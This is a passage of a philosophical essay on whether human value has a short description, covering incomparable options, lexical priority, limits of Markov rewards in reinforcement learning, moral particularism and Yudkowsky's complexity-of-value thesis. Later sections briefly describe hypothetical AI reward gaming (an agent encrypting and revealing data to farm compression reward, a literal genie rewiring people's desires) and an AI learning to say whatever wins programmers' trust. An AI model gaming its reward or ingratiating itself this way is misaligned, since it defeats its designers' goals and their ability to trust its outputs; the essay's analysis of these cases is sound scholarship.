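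Two rankings could not reproduce these verdicts, even for somebody who had never seen the scores. Since a₁ and b₁ are incomparable, some ranking must put a₁ above b₁, or else all of them would agree that b₁ is better. The same is true of the other two partnerships. But no ranking can do this for two partnerships at once. If one put a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂, it would also have to put b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁, because those verdicts are definite. The ranking would then run a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and back to a₁, which is impossible. So each of the three partnerships needs its own ranking.

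This is a lower bound on the number of rankings, not on the length of the theory's description. With a hundred partnerships, the same pattern needs a hundred rankings, but one sentence still describes it: each *b* beats every *a* except its own partner. The number of rankings may also differ from the number of basic values, because a single ranking may mix several of them.

The usual reply is that the gaps are in our knowledge or our language, not in the values. The woman may not know which career is better, and if her uncertainty is large, another £100 won't resolve it. Or "better" may be vague, so that accounting is better on some precise meanings of the word and skydiving on others. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but stipulating that accounting is the better career would leave the woman's question open.

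The two replies differ in how many rankings the theory needs. If "better" is vague, each precise meaning gives a complete ranking, and an option is definitely better if it ranks higher on all of them, so the theory still needs several rankings to describe the gaps. If people are merely ignorant, one ranking may be correct. One ranking could also be enough if an adequate theory does not have to reproduce the gaps. Of the fifteen pairs among the six lives, six have definite verdicts and nine are gaps, and the single ranking b₁, b₂, b₃, a₁, a₂, a₃ agrees with all six verdicts. Rawls could have accepted this ranking, because he set aside cases that competent judges could not decide.

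### One value before another

Some pluralists give one value strict priority. Suppose that any gain in freedom, however small, outweighs any gain in pleasure, and that pleasure matters only when two outcomes have equal freedom. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It ranks every pair of outcomes, but the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that if freedom varies continuously, no assignment of real numbers to outcomes can match the ranking.

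The proof uses two outcomes at each level of freedom, one with no pleasure and one with some. The outcome with pleasure must get a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers, and every gap on the number line contains a fraction. The gaps for different levels of freedom can't overlap, because every outcome at a higher level beats every outcome at a lower one. Each level would therefore have a fraction to itself. But Georg Cantor proved that a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for every level of freedom.

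Debreu's result again concerns form rather than length. The lexical rule takes one sentence and is, if anything, shorter than a weighted sum, which has to state how much pleasure makes up for a unit of freedom. The result also depends on freedom varying continuously. If freedom came in whole units and pleasure ranged from 0 up to but not including 1, the sum of freedom and pleasure would represent the lexical ranking.

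Strict priority has a worse problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) lists continuity among the standard axioms of rational choice. Continuity requires that if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, some gamble between *p* and *r* is better than *q*. Let *q* be a person's present life, *p* the same life with far more pleasure, and *r* a life with very slightly less freedom. If she compares expected freedom first, she must reject every gamble between *p* and *r*, even one with only a one-in-a-billion chance of *r*, which violates continuity. Almost everything people do slightly changes the risk to somebody's freedom, so pleasure would hardly ever affect a decision.

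Weaker forms of priority avoid this, but each has a drawback. The formula 1,000f + p, where f is freedom and p is pleasure, gives freedom a large weight, but 1,001 units of pleasure still outweigh one unit of freedom. With f + p/(1 + p), no amount of pleasure makes up for the loss of a whole unit of freedom. However, once p reaches 99, all further pleasure combined adds less than a hundredth of a unit of value. A pluralist could instead give freedom priority only until people have enough of it. She must then say how much is enough and explain why even a tiny shortfall matters more than any amount of pleasure.

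### Values that depend on the past

Desert makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about. Suppose one man lives in comfort while another sits in prison. Most people think this is better if the prisoner committed a murder than if the comfortable man did. If every trace of the murder has disappeared, the two cases may now be exactly alike, and a theory that counts only their present features must rank them equally. Promises raise the same problem for acts. Whether a woman should give £100 to her neighbour may depend on whether she promised it to her sister last week.

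Other values also seem to depend on the past. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, applies Moore's warning to whole lives, where the simplest view is that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. That view conflicts with the preference for happiness that rises over a life rather than falls. According to Jonathan Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Derek Parfit held that inequality doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people come into existence whose lives are worth living but less good than those of the people already there.

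Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, have studied this restriction in detail. They give an agent a numerical reward at each step, and it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, with no reference to what happened before. Many researchers have assumed that a suitable reward could capture any goal.

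*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that this assumption fails for some goals in some environments. One example is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that same direction. A judge who sentences two people for identical crimes poses a similar problem. She may be strict with both or lenient with both, but she must not treat them differently. Each policy's total is a reward for the first sentence plus a discounted reward for the second. The totals for strict–strict and lenient–lenient together contain the same four rewards as those for strict–lenient and lenient–strict, so the two consistent policies can't both score above the two inconsistent ones.

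"Treat like cases alike" is nevertheless a very short rule, and a reward can express it once the description of the second case includes the sentence given in the first. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that Markov rewards failed to express some of these sets in nearly every setting. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived examples, but this is weaker evidence about human values, which presumably have more pattern than random sets.

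Whether a single Markov reward is enough also depends on what it must do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward ranks that policy best. But an agent may never find the best policy, so they require the reward to rank all policies correctly. By that standard, a single Markov reward can replace several only if the designer's rule for combining them amounts to a weighted sum. This rules out strict priority, except in trivial cases, as well as thresholds and judging a policy by the value it serves worst.

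Markov rewards also fail to capture aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The natural way to express this preference is to apply a curve to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces the curved total across all possible histories.

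Skalse and Abate's last class of goals concerns what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Freedom seems to be a value of this kind. A contented servant who is forbidden to leave lacks freedom, even though she would never leave and may spend her days just as she would if she were allowed to. In any one known environment, a designer can express the goal of being able to return as an ordinary reward by listing the states from which return is possible, though the list could be very long and the goal itself takes one sentence. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express such a goal in every environment, unless the goal never really depended on what was possible.

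Pitis considers a person who values both work and play but discounts them differently. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so she plays today. She faces the same choice every day, so she plays forever and gets the worst of the three results. Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine values with different discount factors while meeting the standard axioms, keeping today's plans consistent with tomorrow's, and treating two options as equal whenever they are equal on every value.

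His repair needs only one more number per value. After each day, the person multiplies her weight on each value by its discount factor. By the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she keeps to her plan. Ten values would need ten running numbers, which adds very little to the length of the theory. (How much memory promises require is a separate question.)

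Later work has mostly made these limits more exact. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues. Under certain assumptions about what it means to prefer one policy to another, a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how delay affects value. Gaps in a person's ranking of careers violate the completeness axiom, and strict priority violates continuity. Abel and Ho also describe a 2025 proposal by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues to let the agent remember one extra number, a running stock of reward, so that it can pursue goals such as keeping the total within a certain range.

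## Whether moral judgement can be put into principles at all

The formulas for combining values get longer when values interact or depend on the past, but they are all finite. Anyone who uses them assumes that some finite formula would match people's verdicts. Particularists doubt this. They hold that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of general principles, and some add that no finite set of principles could capture what a good judge knows. If that is true, nobody could write down a complete moral theory. Their opponents, the generalists, think that morality has principles even if nobody has found them all.

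Particularists disagree about how much to claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version may be that principles exist but are at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need. This claim is about what people with good moral judgement need, so it could be true even if a few short principles captured all of morality. Only the bolder claim, that no finite set of principles could capture morality, bears directly on complexity.

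### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that a kind person needs more than a rule about sparing people's feelings to reliably notice when a situation calls for kindness. Sometimes a decision will upset one person but another person has a right to it, and she has to see that the right matters more in that case. She therefore also needs a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, all the other virtues.

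A fixed ranking of concerns would not be enough either. A man might miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble because he sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters that evening. On another evening a different fact might matter more, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation. He thinks that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to her, even though she has not changed her mind.

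McDowell gives little direct argument for this claim, which he thinks should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader. He mostly attacks the prejudice, which is the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that somebody could state. In an example he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted both his understanding of the instruction and ours. McDowell concludes that people apply a rule in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this, moral judgement can depend on it too and still be right or wrong.

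This removes an objection to McDowell's claim but doesn't establish the claim. "Add 2" is about as short as a rule can be, and Wittgenstein's argument about following it doesn't make it any longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that an argument that applies wherever people use concepts is little threat to traditional moral theory. Kant's followers would be very happy if his supreme principle of morality had the same standing as a basic rule of logic.

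### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues instead from the holism of reasons, the view that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives the example of returning something borrowed, which is usually good, but wrong if the lender turns out to have stolen it.

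Holism is compatible with a short formula. The formula for the man who enjoys watching a beating was V = 2x₁ − 5x₂ − 4x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for his pleasure and x₂ for the cruel scene. Pleasure adds 2 to the value of the outcome when there is no cruelty and subtracts 2 when there is, so even a theory with only three weights can reverse the effect of pleasure. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge find holism in Kant as well. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with Kant's supreme principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Conversely, Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz reject holism but doubt that there are finite, exceptionless principles.

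Dancy replies that if reasons behave holistically, any principles that happened to be true would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they are accidents makes no difference to how complex a moral theory must be, because an accidental pattern takes no more bits to describe than one with a deep explanation.

To get from holism to the bolder claim, particularists also need the premise that no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that this premise undermines their own talk of reasons. If a promise to meet a friend counts in favour of going, it should help to make going right. But if nobody could state, even in principle, how the promise combines with the other reasons, it is unclear what "help" means. Berker argues that a particularist who drops the premise must accept many exceptionless principles.

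### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

Particularists also appeal to shapelessness, the thesis that the acts a moral word describes share no pattern that can be stated without moral words. A beating, a joke, a silence or a true remark at the wrong moment can each be cruel, though most jokes and silences are not. Defining cruelty as "knowingly causing pain" avoids moral words, but the definition includes what dentists do and excludes the cruelty of people who don't bother to notice the pain they cause.

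The thesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include any such pattern, though someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover one. In the strong form, no such pattern exists. Examples like these support the weak form but not the strong one, which is the only one that excludes a finite rule.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which first appeared in 2000. They begin with the way new facts change a verdict. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to the first verdict. As Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs it, their argument against shapelessness then runs roughly as follows:

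1. People apply moral words to acts because of what the acts are like in other respects.
2. Nobody learns a moral word by meeting every act to which it applies. A learner meets a finite number of examples.
3. She can then apply the word to new cases, and competent speakers mostly agree with her.
4. If the acts had nothing in common apart from the word, her success would be inexplicable.
5. So they have something in common, and she has picked it up, though it may be enormously complex.

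The common pattern can be a list of alternatives. Wittgenstein thought that no single feature is common to all games. One game may share a feature (F1) with a second, the second may share another (F2) with a third, and the third may share yet another (F3) with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out that all four then have the feature "F1 or F2 or F3". This is a real pattern because those features can help a learner classify a fifth game, which a list of the four games could not do.

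The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose two people who learned "cruel" from different examples each judge twenty new acts. If there were no pattern and they had an even chance of agreeing on each act, they would agree on all twenty about once in a million tries. Ordinary speakers agree on obvious cases far more often than that, so chance can't explain their agreement.

### How much a learner can pick up

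The fact that people can learn a moral concept puts a limit on its complexity, but a limited one. Suppose a teacher takes a child through m cases and answers only "cruel" or "not cruel". There are 2ᵐ possible series of answers, so these lessons can lead the child to at most 2ᵐ different concepts. For someone who already knows the cases and how the child learns, about m bits are therefore enough to pick out the concept she ends up with:

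K(concept | cases, learner) ≤ m + c,

where c is a small constant. A thousand such lessons add at most about a thousand bits. Real teachers also explain their verdicts, which raises the figure, but the total is still finite.

This is a conditional description length, and it leaves out whatever the child brought to the lessons, such as her emotions and her sense of which situations are alike. Someone writing for a reader who had none of these would have to describe them too. A 500-page book with 2,000 characters on each page contains 8 million bits, at eight bits per character. The argument from learning gives us good reason to think that moral judgement follows a pattern, but no reason to think that a full description of it, including what the child started with, would fit in such a book.

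### How particularists answer

Tsu collects several particularist answers, including a dilemma from Jay Garfield. If the common pattern were enormously complex, people could not learn it, and if it were short, somebody would have stated it by now. But people can learn patterns they cannot state. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could give the rule it breaks.

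Other answers come from psychology and logic. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise that a robin is a bird faster than they recognise that a penguin is, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds instead of a feature that all birds share. John Horty describes understanding a concept as knowing defaults, such as "birds fly", and when they fail. Both accounts count against a single feature common to all cruel acts, but they are compatible with a finite rule, since a program could store some typical cases and a measure of similarity, or a list of defaults and exceptions.

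McDowell agrees that it is remarkable how pupils learn to apply a word correctly to new cases after so little teaching, but thinks it would be even more remarkable if they had to guess a universal formula from a few examples. In his view, teaching changes how sensitive pupils are to similarities, against a background of human nature and shared ways of living. Tsu gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why the term applies.

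On this account, the pattern lies in people's responses, not in the acts themselves. But a program with a good enough model of those people could work out what they would call pious, though such a program might be vastly longer than any moral code. McDowell's answer therefore makes a short list of principles less likely, but it doesn't show that no finite rule exists. Tsu himself notes that McDowell claims only that the acts need not share a pattern.

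Dancy gives morality some structure by treating certain reasons as defaults. If pain is bad by default, its badness in a given case needs no further explanation, but something must explain any case where it isn't bad.

### Principles that leave something out

Several philosophers accept principles but deny that those principles settle every case. Ross, for example, thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though some other duty may count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such principles contributory, as opposed to absolute principles, which would make every breach of a promise wrong overall. Ross's list of duties is short, but he thought it pointless to look for exceptionless principles about what to do when duties conflict. A complete theory could therefore still be complex, because if the verdicts on different combinations of duties followed no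 pattern, it would need a separate entry for each combination.

Richard Holton builds exceptions into moral principles. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then it is wrong. The added clause means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Lying to a would-be murderer is therefore not a counterexample, because another principle supersedes the one about lying. But applying any of these principles requires knowing whether another supersedes it. Holton also allows that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth, so the list may be endless even if each principle is short.

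McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and still defend a complete code. They start from a person of practical wisdom, who can reliably judge correctly in a full range of new situations. They argue that she could do this only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of conditions affect those reasons in regular ways. They conclude that she must have internalised a "finite and manageable set" of exceptionless principles that covers all of morality.

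*Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) objects that this conflates several explanatory tasks. A particularist may be able to explain how a particular person knows that a given act is right without explaining how anyone could know every moral truth. Others doubt that even a wise person would be reliable in completely unfamiliar circumstances. A wise person's reliability is some evidence that a finite rule exists, but the rule may not be manageable, since her brain could store one far too long for her to state.

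### Short rules, long rules and no rule

Description length makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose we number the possible moral cases 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Let Dₙ be the string of correct verdicts on the first n cases, and let K(Dₙ | n) be the length of the shortest program that prints Dₙ when given n. If morality consists of short principles, this length might never exceed 10,000 bits. If it consists of a long but finite rule, the length might rise to a billion bits and then stop rising. If there is no rule, the length has no upper bound.

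The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces much of the view's appeal to the observation that principles have exceptions, and that the exceptions often have exceptions too. For example, a person should return what she has borrowed unless the lender stole it, but perhaps she should return even a stolen thing if it is medicine that the lender's child needs tonight. If the exceptions stop after a page, the rule is short, but they might instead run to a million pages or go on forever without any pattern. Holism is compatible with all three possibilities, because in each of them returning a borrowed thing is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

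A program can reproduce any finite list of verdicts by storing it, so no collection of actual verdicts could show that there is no rule. Even if there were no rule, an adequate theory could still be short. Suppose one short principle gives the right verdict in every case except numbers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the verdicts follow no pattern. Every finite code then fails somewhere, as McDowell predicts. But only seven of the first million cases are irregular, so the short principle is right in at least 999,993 of them. It could still be a disastrous guide if the irregular cases included the ones with the most at stake.

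### Neural networks as a test

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could judge moral cases without principles, since they learn from examples without being given explicit rules. Marcello Guarini explored this suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* by training simple recurrent networks to classify a small set of moral cases. These networks process a description piece by piece and retain a trace of the earlier pieces. He concluded that particularists have some insights but underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle. He also doubted that Dancy's view can explain why the similarities people rely on in moral analogies come in degrees. The experiments used so few cases that they are mainly of historical interest. Tsu has since defended particularism about moral perception against critics who think perceiving moral properties requires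 rules.

A trained network is itself a finite rule. One with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down, about as much as 2,000 books of 500 pages each. If it gave the right verdict on every case in some range, it would be a finite rule for that range, though a much shorter one might do as well. How closely today's models match human verdicts is an empirical question. Particularists could reasonably deny that the weights amount to moral principles, because they and their opponents generally agree that a principle must explain why acts are right or wrong, and a complete mapping from facts to verdicts may explain nothing.

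## The argument that human value has no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has argued since 2007 that any adequate theory of value is finite but far too long for anyone to write down. His claim, the complexity of value thesis, is about the goals a programmer might give a powerful AI, but most of his arguments for it are about people.

### What the thesis claims

According to Arbital, the thesis is true if no practical and acceptable way of developing AI lets developers reliably identify a short specification of an AI's goals that would achieve enough of the possible value when the AI runs. This definition rules out schemes such as re-running evolution as unacceptable, and it does not specify how much of the possible value is enough.

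Because of the word "knowable", the thesis could be true even if a short, adequate goal existed. For example, a ten-line goal might produce a wonderful future, but nobody could tell it apart from millions of ten-line goals that would produce a terrible one. The thesis is therefore easier to defend than the claim that no short, adequate goal exists, although Yudkowsky argues for both.

The thesis covers only direct statements of what to pursue, such as "maximise happiness" together with a hand-written rule for recognising happiness. In a reply below the entry, Yudkowsky says that he is arguing against the programmer who thinks "The One True Goal is X, which I shall now hardcode." He excludes indirect solutions, which tell the AI to find out what people want, and favours one himself. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and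 then refine them by reflection.

Arbital does not estimate how long an adequate theory would be. It denies that Frankena's list of values would fit on one page of code (about 16,000 bits, at 2,000 characters per page). But its illustrations use a specification of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, which would fit on half a page.

The entry derives the thesis from three claims. Two concern how long a description of value must be. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to produce very good outcomes either. The third claim, the fragility of value, concerns what happens when a theory is slightly wrong.

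If no simple rule generates the facts, no elegant principle reproduces them, but a simple instruction can still give a good result by luck. For example, a woman's ranking of a thousand films might have no pattern, so that describing it takes about 8,500 bits, yet "show her the longest one" might pick a film she loves. Someone who only wants to please her doesn't need the whole ranking. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that goals with short descriptions are unlikely to do well by luck.

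### The contrast with factual reasoning

People who expect value to be simple may be thinking of science, where a few principles explain a great deal. Yudkowsky agrees that factual reasoning has a simple core, which may contain little more than a preference for simpler hypotheses and for hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and notice plots. Understanding the motion of the planets played no part in that selection, but brains that handled the everyday problems well had enough of the core to discover general relativity later.

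If value has no such core, good moral judgement on familiar problems won't carry over to new ones in the same way. An AI might learn to judge well about promises, theft and medical care, then misjudge badly whether to copy a person's mind, because the answer depends on something people value that the earlier cases never involved. Arbital adds that programmers should distrust an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, since it has more likely learned to say whatever makes them trust it.

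The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the two preferences are a method for finding facts, and the facts themselves can take a great deal of space to write down. The counterpart in ethics would be a method for finding out what is valuable, which could be short even if the resulting list were very long. Yudkowsky could reply that factual reasoning has a source of correction that the pursuit of a goal lacks. A person with a false belief about snakes will eventually observe something that contradicts it, but an AI with the wrong goal can achieve it completely without encountering anything it would count as a mistake.

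### Many drives from one criterion

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives the main positive argument for intrinsic complexity, which is based on evolution. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies a gene leaves, including those in relatives. If people valued only fitness, human value might have a fairly short description. Yudkowsky thinks creatures with only that value are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew food helped them reproduce, and a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a burden on them, and then kill herself.

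Selection didn't produce such creatures, because the animals it acted on could not think far ahead. A squirrel can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Selection favoured brains that made eating fat rewarding in itself, because the reward came at once and eating fat had usually led to more offspring later. Rewards also evolved for sex, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances.

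When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used the ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. This took a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing all the old rewards with a single concern for fitness would have meant rebuilding the brain, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. The single criterion of fitness therefore "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", in Yudkowsky's phrase, and people use contraception, eat chocolate and listen to Bach without caring whether it brings them more descendants.

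*Fake Utility Functions* (2007) applies this to love. A mother does not start loving her daughter because she has worked out that doing so would promote some other value. People also don't derive a child's love for a parent, or the love between a man and a woman, from another kind of love or from anything else.

The evolutionary argument explains well why these desires don't reduce to a desire for offspring, but it is much less informative about how long a description of them would be. "A thousand" is a figure of speech. Taken literally, a thousand drives at 100 bits each would take only 100,000 bits, or about six pages. If each drive responded to so many fine details of a situation that describing it took a million bits, the total would be a billion bits.

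Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, add evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that the brain values things through at least two systems. One repeats actions that brought rewards before, and another evaluates actions by their likely outcomes.

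The photograph experiment shows that people are poor at explaining their own choices. That makes their values hard to discover, but those values could still have a short description, just as a secret code can have only four digits. The two systems show that the process of choosing is complicated. But Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the forward-looking system might contain a consistent set of values that the cruder system prevents people from acting on. In that case, much of the complexity in people's behaviour would not come from their values.

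### What fits in the genome

If people's basic drives come from evolution, the size of the genome limits how complex those drives can be. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four chemical bases, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hence

K(innate drives | environment, machinery) ≤ 6,000,000,000 + c,

where c is a small constant and "machinery" means everything that turns a genome into a person. Six billion bits would fill about 750 books of 500 pages each. The genome must also specify livers, bones and an immune system, so the drives can't have it all to themselves.

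Like the limit on what a child can learn from examples, this is a conditional description length, and it leaves out a lot. Culture adds values that no genome contains, such as an academic's horror of plagiarism. People also come to care about particular things around them, such as their village or a grandfather's watch. And a genome does nothing without an egg cell, a womb and the chemistry that uses it to make proteins.

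The limit is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis, because a theory could be much longer than one page of code and still fit in 750 books. It suggests that a computer might be able to handle even a long theory of innate value. An ordinary phone could store 750 megabytes of moral theory, although nobody could write that much by hand.

### Counting strings

Yudkowsky also has a mathematical reason to expect short principles to fail, which is that there are far more long strings than short programs. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. A program that saves at least 10 bytes can have at most 7,920 bits, and there are only 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1 programs of that length or less. Each program produces at most one string, so the share of strings that any program can shorten by 10 bytes is less than

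2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁷⁹,

or about one in 600 billion trillion. Arbital gives the share as fewer than 1 in 1,024. That is true but far too weak, and it seems to confuse bytes with bits. There are 2⁷⁹⁹⁰ programs exactly 10 bits shorter than the string, which is one for every 1,024 strings.

The counting argument applies to strings chosen at random, and hardly any string that people care about is like that. An astronomer's table of where Mars appeared on each of a thousand nights has a short description, though almost no other table of that size does, because the law of gravity and a few starting figures generate nearly all of it. Someone who used the counting argument before Newton to argue that planetary motion could have no simple law would have been wrong.

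The argument applies to human values only if they resemble a random string. The best reason to think they do is that many accidents of evolution shaped human desires, and a description of the result might have to record each accident separately. But evolved things also have many patterns. For example, the left side of a body is nearly a mirror image of the right. And since every drive once helped people's ancestors reproduce, a biologist who had never met a human could probably guess that we like sugar and care for our children. Human values are therefore unlikely to be as patternless as coin flips, and counting strings can't show how close they come.

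### Testing short principles

One can also test proposed principles one by one, as Muehlhauser and Helm do by imagining a genie that can reshape the whole universe and takes its instructions literally. If told to minimise suffering, the genie would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it would probably rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. That would be easier than building a world to suit their current desires, which are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's. Muehlhauser and Helm concede they can't show that every theory fails, and they leave more than a dozen untested, including rule utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

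Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, proposed a principle that looks very different from the usual moral theories. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, suggested that intelligent agents "function or should function" by storing everything they observe and finding ever shorter ways to encode it. Schmidhuber (2010) rewards an agent for improvements in its model of the world. If the model works by compressing the agent's observations, the reward is

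reward = L_old − L_new,

where L_old is the number of bits the record takes before the agent learns something, and L_new is the number afterwards.

Science does well by this standard. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives the example of general relativity, which compactly explains many observations that Newton's theory got wrong. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed the principle at a conference in 2009 as the one goal an AI would need, and said it would also lead the AI to create art.

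Yudkowsky replied from the audience with a counterexample. An AI with this goal could build a device that encrypts a long run of 1s and later reveals the key. If the run is a million digits long, the digits look random and take a million bits to store until the key appears. A thousand bits may then be enough, which would earn the AI a reward of about 999,000 bits. The AI could repeat this with new keys indefinitely and collect more reward than it would from doing any amount of physics.

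The principle also fails in more ordinary cases. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain with an injection she has given ten thousand times learns nothing from it, and neither does the patient, so on this principle the injection achieves nothing of value. Schmidhuber's theory is more plausible as an account of curiosity. One of his reasons for compressing observations is that it helps an agent predict the future and so achieve its goals, which assumes that the agent has goals besides compression.

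*Fake Utility Functions* describes a general way to detect this problem. Yudkowsky had met people who thought that an AI should simply maximise complexity. When he asked about a mother's love, they answered that the AI would encourage it because the relationship between parent and child is so complex. But an AI that maximised only complexity would look for something more complex than families. And if these people valued only complexity, they would think a mother's love worthless whenever it made the world simpler. They recommended complexity because they thought it would lead to love, so they valued love too.

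Empowerment is a more recent candidate, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has. Roughly, an agent that keeps more options open has more empowerment. If the effects of its actions are certain, its empowerment over a given period is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations it could bring about, so eight possible situations give three bits.

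Empowerment ignores whether a person's options are good. A woman who can choose among 1,024 ways to spend the day with people she loves has ten bits of empowerment, and so does a woman who can choose among 1,024 kinds of pain. Marrying, having a child or making a promise also counts as a loss by this measure, because each closes off options. Keeping options open is often sensible for someone who doesn't yet know what she wants, but that makes it a means to other things.

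Some proposals are short in English but long when written as a program. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using what they learn as the permanent values of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories* (2008) Yudkowsky recalls predicting that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a reliable recogniser of human expressions. He may well be right, but a reliable recogniser is itself a large program, so relying on one to make the theory safer also makes the theory longer.

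### Wei Dai's challenge

These failures would matter less if people didn't yet know what they valued. A woman may reject every simple goal she hears because her values are complicated or because she is still unsure what they are. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and AI, challenged Yudkowsky's thesis on this point in 2011.

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Dai had already warned against the related mistake of assuming that a complex outcome must come from complex values. In 2011 he accepted that people have many separate drives. But if someone's values are those she would hold in reflective equilibrium, many of her drives may be mere habits she would discard. Boredom may be one example. Most people dislike the idea of a future in which everyone happily repeats one experience for ever. Dai feels boredom too, but he could find no clear reason to turn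 the feeling into a value. When he asked himself why a future without challenges put him off, his only explanation was that he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that.

For Dai, then, the fact that he would not give any simple goal to an AI today shows little, because he might choose one after thinking for longer. He also regards the failure to find a good simple goal as weak evidence, since the number of goals short enough to write by hand is enormous. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, and philosophers have examined only a handful of principles. (They did not pick them at random, of course, so each failure counts for more than one in 10³⁰⁰.)

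Muehlhauser and Helm partly agree with him, conceding that people's values after reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify". For example, someone who could choose her own preferences might not choose to keep craving ice cream.

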